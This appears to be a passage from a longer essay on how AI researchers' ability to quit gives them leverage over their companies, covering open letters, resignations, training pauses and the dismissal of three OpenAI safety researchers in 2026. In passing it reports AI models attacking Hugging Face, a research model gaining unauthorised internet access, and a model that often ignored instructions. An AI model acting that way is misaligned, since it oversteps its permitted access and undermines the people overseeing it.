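In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation is getting worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Managers listen more carefully to someone who might really leave, so the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem may leave first, and the organisation then loses its most forceful critics.

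Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a launch by two weeks would cost an AI company $10 million, and its chief executive thinks the delay would avert $4 million of expected harm. Replacing a top researcher costs $20 million, and each one who asks for the delay has a 5% chance of quitting if the company refuses. Each request then adds 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million to the expected cost of refusing. If seven researchers ask, refusing costs $11 million ($4 million in harm plus $7 million in expected replacement costs), so the company does better to wait. Staff who are equally likely to quit but cost $200,000 to replace add only $10,000 each, so it would take more than 600 of them to have the same effect.

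The executive also has to believe the threat. OpenAI's staff made a very credible threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was chief executive again within days.

The best AI researchers are in very short supply. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that companies competing for them have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many also have favourable share-vesting terms, so they probably lose less money by leaving. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

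### A cancelled donation and two state bills

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that promotes AI. Some researchers openly criticised the group, and Brockman dropped the plan. Of Curi's examples, this comes closest to showing that objections changed a decision, because there was a definite plan and employees had objected to the group it would fund. However, Curi does not report why Brockman dropped the plan, and cancelling a donation doesn't make any model safer.

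OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. It had resisted regulation, but by October 2026 it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi they had helped push the company towards working with lawmakers. A spokesperson said OpenAI has a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it is advancing.

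These explanations overlap, since executives learn much of what the technology can do from the researchers who build and test it. A researcher who shows an executive an alarming test result both supplies evidence and applies pressure. A third explanation comes from people close to the companies, who told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now expected some regulation, so they were trying to shape the rules. Last-minute support for a bill fits that explanation well, because a company gains little by opposing a law it expects to pass.

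Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

### A letter that chief executives also signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave a later figure of 1,324. Korbak and colleagues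 put the number from OpenAI at 394.

Signing together is safer than objecting alone, because a company can't easily punish 394 people. These signers were in little danger anyway, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the letter. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the government.

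Asking the government made sense because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not co-operating even though both would be better off if both co-operated. But the request also let executives agree with their staff without changing their own plans.

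Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees made a larger demand in another letter, urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Executives could not have met this demand just by signing the letter, because meeting it might have meant giving up a contract.

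The government was also hard to persuade about slowing down. In late September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pledge that President Trump called "morally binding", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). But Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

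### Two resignations and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first of seven posts on X (quoted in paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed people. He called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

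People had resigned over AI safety before Coxon's posts. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a week in February when at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including an Anthropic safety researcher who published a two-page letter with footnotes. Coxon reached far more people, with 169 million views by 13 September, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, so readers had a recent example of the loss of control he was warning about.

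Coxon told Axios that he also gave up his equity, leaving two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's value (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This makes his warning harder to dismiss as an advertisement for how powerful the company's technology is. It doesn't show that his estimate of the danger is right, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

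After leaving Anthropic, Coxon could no longer argue over its next test or launch, but some colleagues who stayed supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade at more than 10%. Other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate". Their support probably made the posts much more persuasive, because they still worked with the company's models and had reasons to defend it. A co-worker's endorsement also helped in the earlier experiments on workplace ideas.

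Amodei then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also published an essay calling on the industry to slow down to give researchers time to develop safeguards. The software blogger paddo describes the essay as a plan to keep building. The reply was friendlier than most dissenters get, but agreeing with a critic is only an acknowledgement until a plan changes. Coxon had accused Anthropic of racing, and a call for everyone to slow down leaves open whether Anthropic will slow down before others do.

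David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company a few weeks later. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Robinson argued that this approach made failures inevitable and that the stakes were rising as the technology became more capable. The essay describes former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. If that is accurate, the company needs stricter rules more than different staff.

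Coxon and Robinson both objected to a company's whole approach, and Joseph Cassidy's memo on Iraq was similarly broad. No single decision could have resolved such objections, but they may still influence public opinion or a new law.

### Whether staff pressure caused the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic held back work several times in the second half of 2026. Neither company gave pressure from employees as a reason.

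| When | What the company did | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused model training | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI slowed some work, delaying its Astra model | The attack, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 | The model was unreliable and often ignored instructions |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
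| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

Axios reported Altman's stated reason for the July pause, and The Straits Times reported the reason for cancelling Astra 6.1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, both published in November, explain the last two decisions.

The public evidence linking these decisions to staff pressure is mostly timing, and for OpenAI it is weak. Two days after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Altman was already attributing the July pause to the attack, and the letter had asked the government, not OpenAI, to act. The September pause followed a security failure. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a possible danger, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel Astra 6.1.

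Employees could still have affected how OpenAI responded to these events. Someone had to notice that Astra 6.1 ignored instructions and report it, though the company might regard that as ordinary testing. An incident can also revive an objection that managers have rejected, just as unexpected events revived some of the healthcare team's stalled suggestions. If staff had spent months asking for better monitoring, executives who wanted to pause after an attack would already have a list of things to fix.

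Anthropic's delay is a better candidate. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, whereas OpenAI gave incidents as the reason for most of its pauses. It also came less than three months after Coxon resigned and Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan. But Amodei had signed the July letter before either of them spoke out, so he may already have favoured a slower pace. Anthropic was also under outside pressure, since the Federal Trade Commission had reportedly begun investigating safety practices there and at OpenAI. Internal records could settle the question if they showed that Anthropic had intended to start training on time until its staff objected.

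### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Curi's account of powerful researchers appeared on 2 October 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says an investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

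The researchers dispute this, and each gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked its IT staff to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
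- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company had tolerated a lot of public criticism. In September, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed them just for their opinions. But a company that wanted to remove a critic would also look for a broken rule, and a rule about information is easy to break when the job involves talking to outsiders.

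OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers with safety backgrounds, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Wang argues that others will lose their jobs in the same way unless employees take a stand.

The dismissals, even if justified, could discourage other staff. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the METR investigation while it was under way. If employees can't tell what they may share, cautious ones will share much less than the company would allow, and an evaluator may never hear about a problem.

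### The dispute in November

OpenAI and Anthropic staff were still talking to reporters in November. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety.

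Mills does not name these people, whereas Coxon's colleagues had spoken out publicly in September. The unnamed people may have been more afraid after the dismissals, or they may just have needed anonymity to discuss secret models.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and cited its training delay. The companies had therefore moved towards their critics' position, but many critics thought they had not moved far enough.

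One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would meet a demand not to release them, but it wouldn't remove the danger, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Whose concerns gain from this leverage

Influence based on scarce skills does little for people a company can easily replace. In the invented example, seven top researchers could obtain a delay that 600 other employees could not. The three dismissals suggest that expertise is not enough either, since all three people had worked on AI safety for years. The effect of a person's departure on the company may matter more. Losing a researcher who trains models may delay the next model, while losing a safety tester may even speed it up. The people whose job is to find dangers could therefore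 have less leverage than the people who build the models.

Prominent researchers can still help their colleagues by asking for a rule that covers everyone. When OpenAI backed down over the non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, other departing employees benefited too. The clear rules on working with outside evaluators that the dismissed researchers requested would similarly help junior staff, who have the most to fear from unclear ones.

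Leverage also works whether or not a concern is sound. In the same example, refusing 11 researchers would cost $11 million even if the $10 million delay averted no harm. Researchers who want a faster release can threaten to leave too. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their threat to leave to reverse a decision by the board, the body meant to oversee the company's leaders.

A large number of signatures can be evidence of danger, because the signatories know the technology well. But the 1,324 signatories had read about the same attack, so their judgments are not independent observations, and the researchers who spoke to Mills disagreed about whether to stop training or look for a fix. It is also easier to collect signatures for a popular cause than for a technical concern. Many people will sign a letter about human extinction, but hardly anyone outside a test team can judge whether 50 tasks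 are enough, and confidentiality may prevent the team from explaining. The two employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring had no petition supporting them.

Researchers with leverage could reduce this problem by demanding an independent review of a disputed danger instead of a particular outcome. An executive would then face consequences for refusing to examine the evidence, but not for rejecting a concern that turned out to be wrong. A junior tester could use the same review.
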